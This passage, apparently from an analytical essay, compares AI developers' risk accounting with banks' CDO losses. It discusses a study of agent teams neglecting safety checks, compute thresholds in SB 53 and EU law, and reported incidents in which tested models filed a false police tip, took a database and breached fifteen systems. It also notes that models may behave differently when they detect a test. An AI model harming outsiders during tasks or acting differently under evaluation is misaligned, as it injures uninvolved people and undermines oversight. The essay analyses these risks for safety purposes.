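| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had a gap of about 16 more missed cases out of 28 on the first task, but the smallest gap on the second. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing a single agent.

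Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a problem they found outside their own part. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

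That is suggestive but not conclusive. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The explanation also fitted the news task less well, and the researchers tested only Claude models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and authorised to change any part of it. At UBS, controllers approved AMPS trades one at a time, and nobody had to decide how many the bank should hold. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves draw on studies of bystanders in emergencies and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

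### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks could have added up their super seniors because each had a face value in dollars. AI harms have no common unit, so there is no meaningful way to add together a false police tip, a stolen database and a small increase in the chance of a biological attack. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, but this threshold applies to single incidents and gives no way to combine many smaller ones.

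The closest AI equivalent to a notional limit is a threshold on the computing power used in training, which regulators can count without judging what a model can do. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and European law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. These thresholds determine which models the rules cover, but they don't cap anything, and they don't measure how often people use a model or what systems it can access. A developer could count some of this directly without first agreeing on a unit of harm. For example, it could count test runs that have live internet access and no safeguards.

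The risk that an AI model will misbehave has no market price, so an underestimate can last until an incident or an outside review exposes it. Super-senior tranches seldom traded, but by late 2007 falling prices forced banks to recognise their losses within months.

The losses also fall on different people. Shareholders of Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch paid for much of their banks' mistakes, and taxpayers helped with the rest. The AI incidents affected the police, the security company and the owners of the fifteen systems, none of whom had any part in deciding to run the tests. A developer can suffer lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but it has no capital requirement that grows with the harm it might do to others. It may therefore have less incentive to count that harm than a bank has to count its own losses.

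Developers have some advantages over banks. A bank could not find out whether a bond insurer would survive a housing crash until one happened, but a developer can replay an incident to see which safeguards work. Anthropic did this and found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Developers can also retrain a model or switch it off, as long as they have not published its weights. But an AI model may act differently when it detects a test, whereas a mortgage security loses the same amount whether or not anyone is running a stress test.

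Anthropic argues that its incidents were serious but narrow. The models kept to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. The company considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards apply. It called the impact of the October cases minimal. The known facts support its view of the damage so far, which is far smaller than the $420 billion of write-downs on mortgage CDOs. They support its forecast about ordinary use less strongly, because most of the October cases arose from everyday work such as filling in forms and collecting data.
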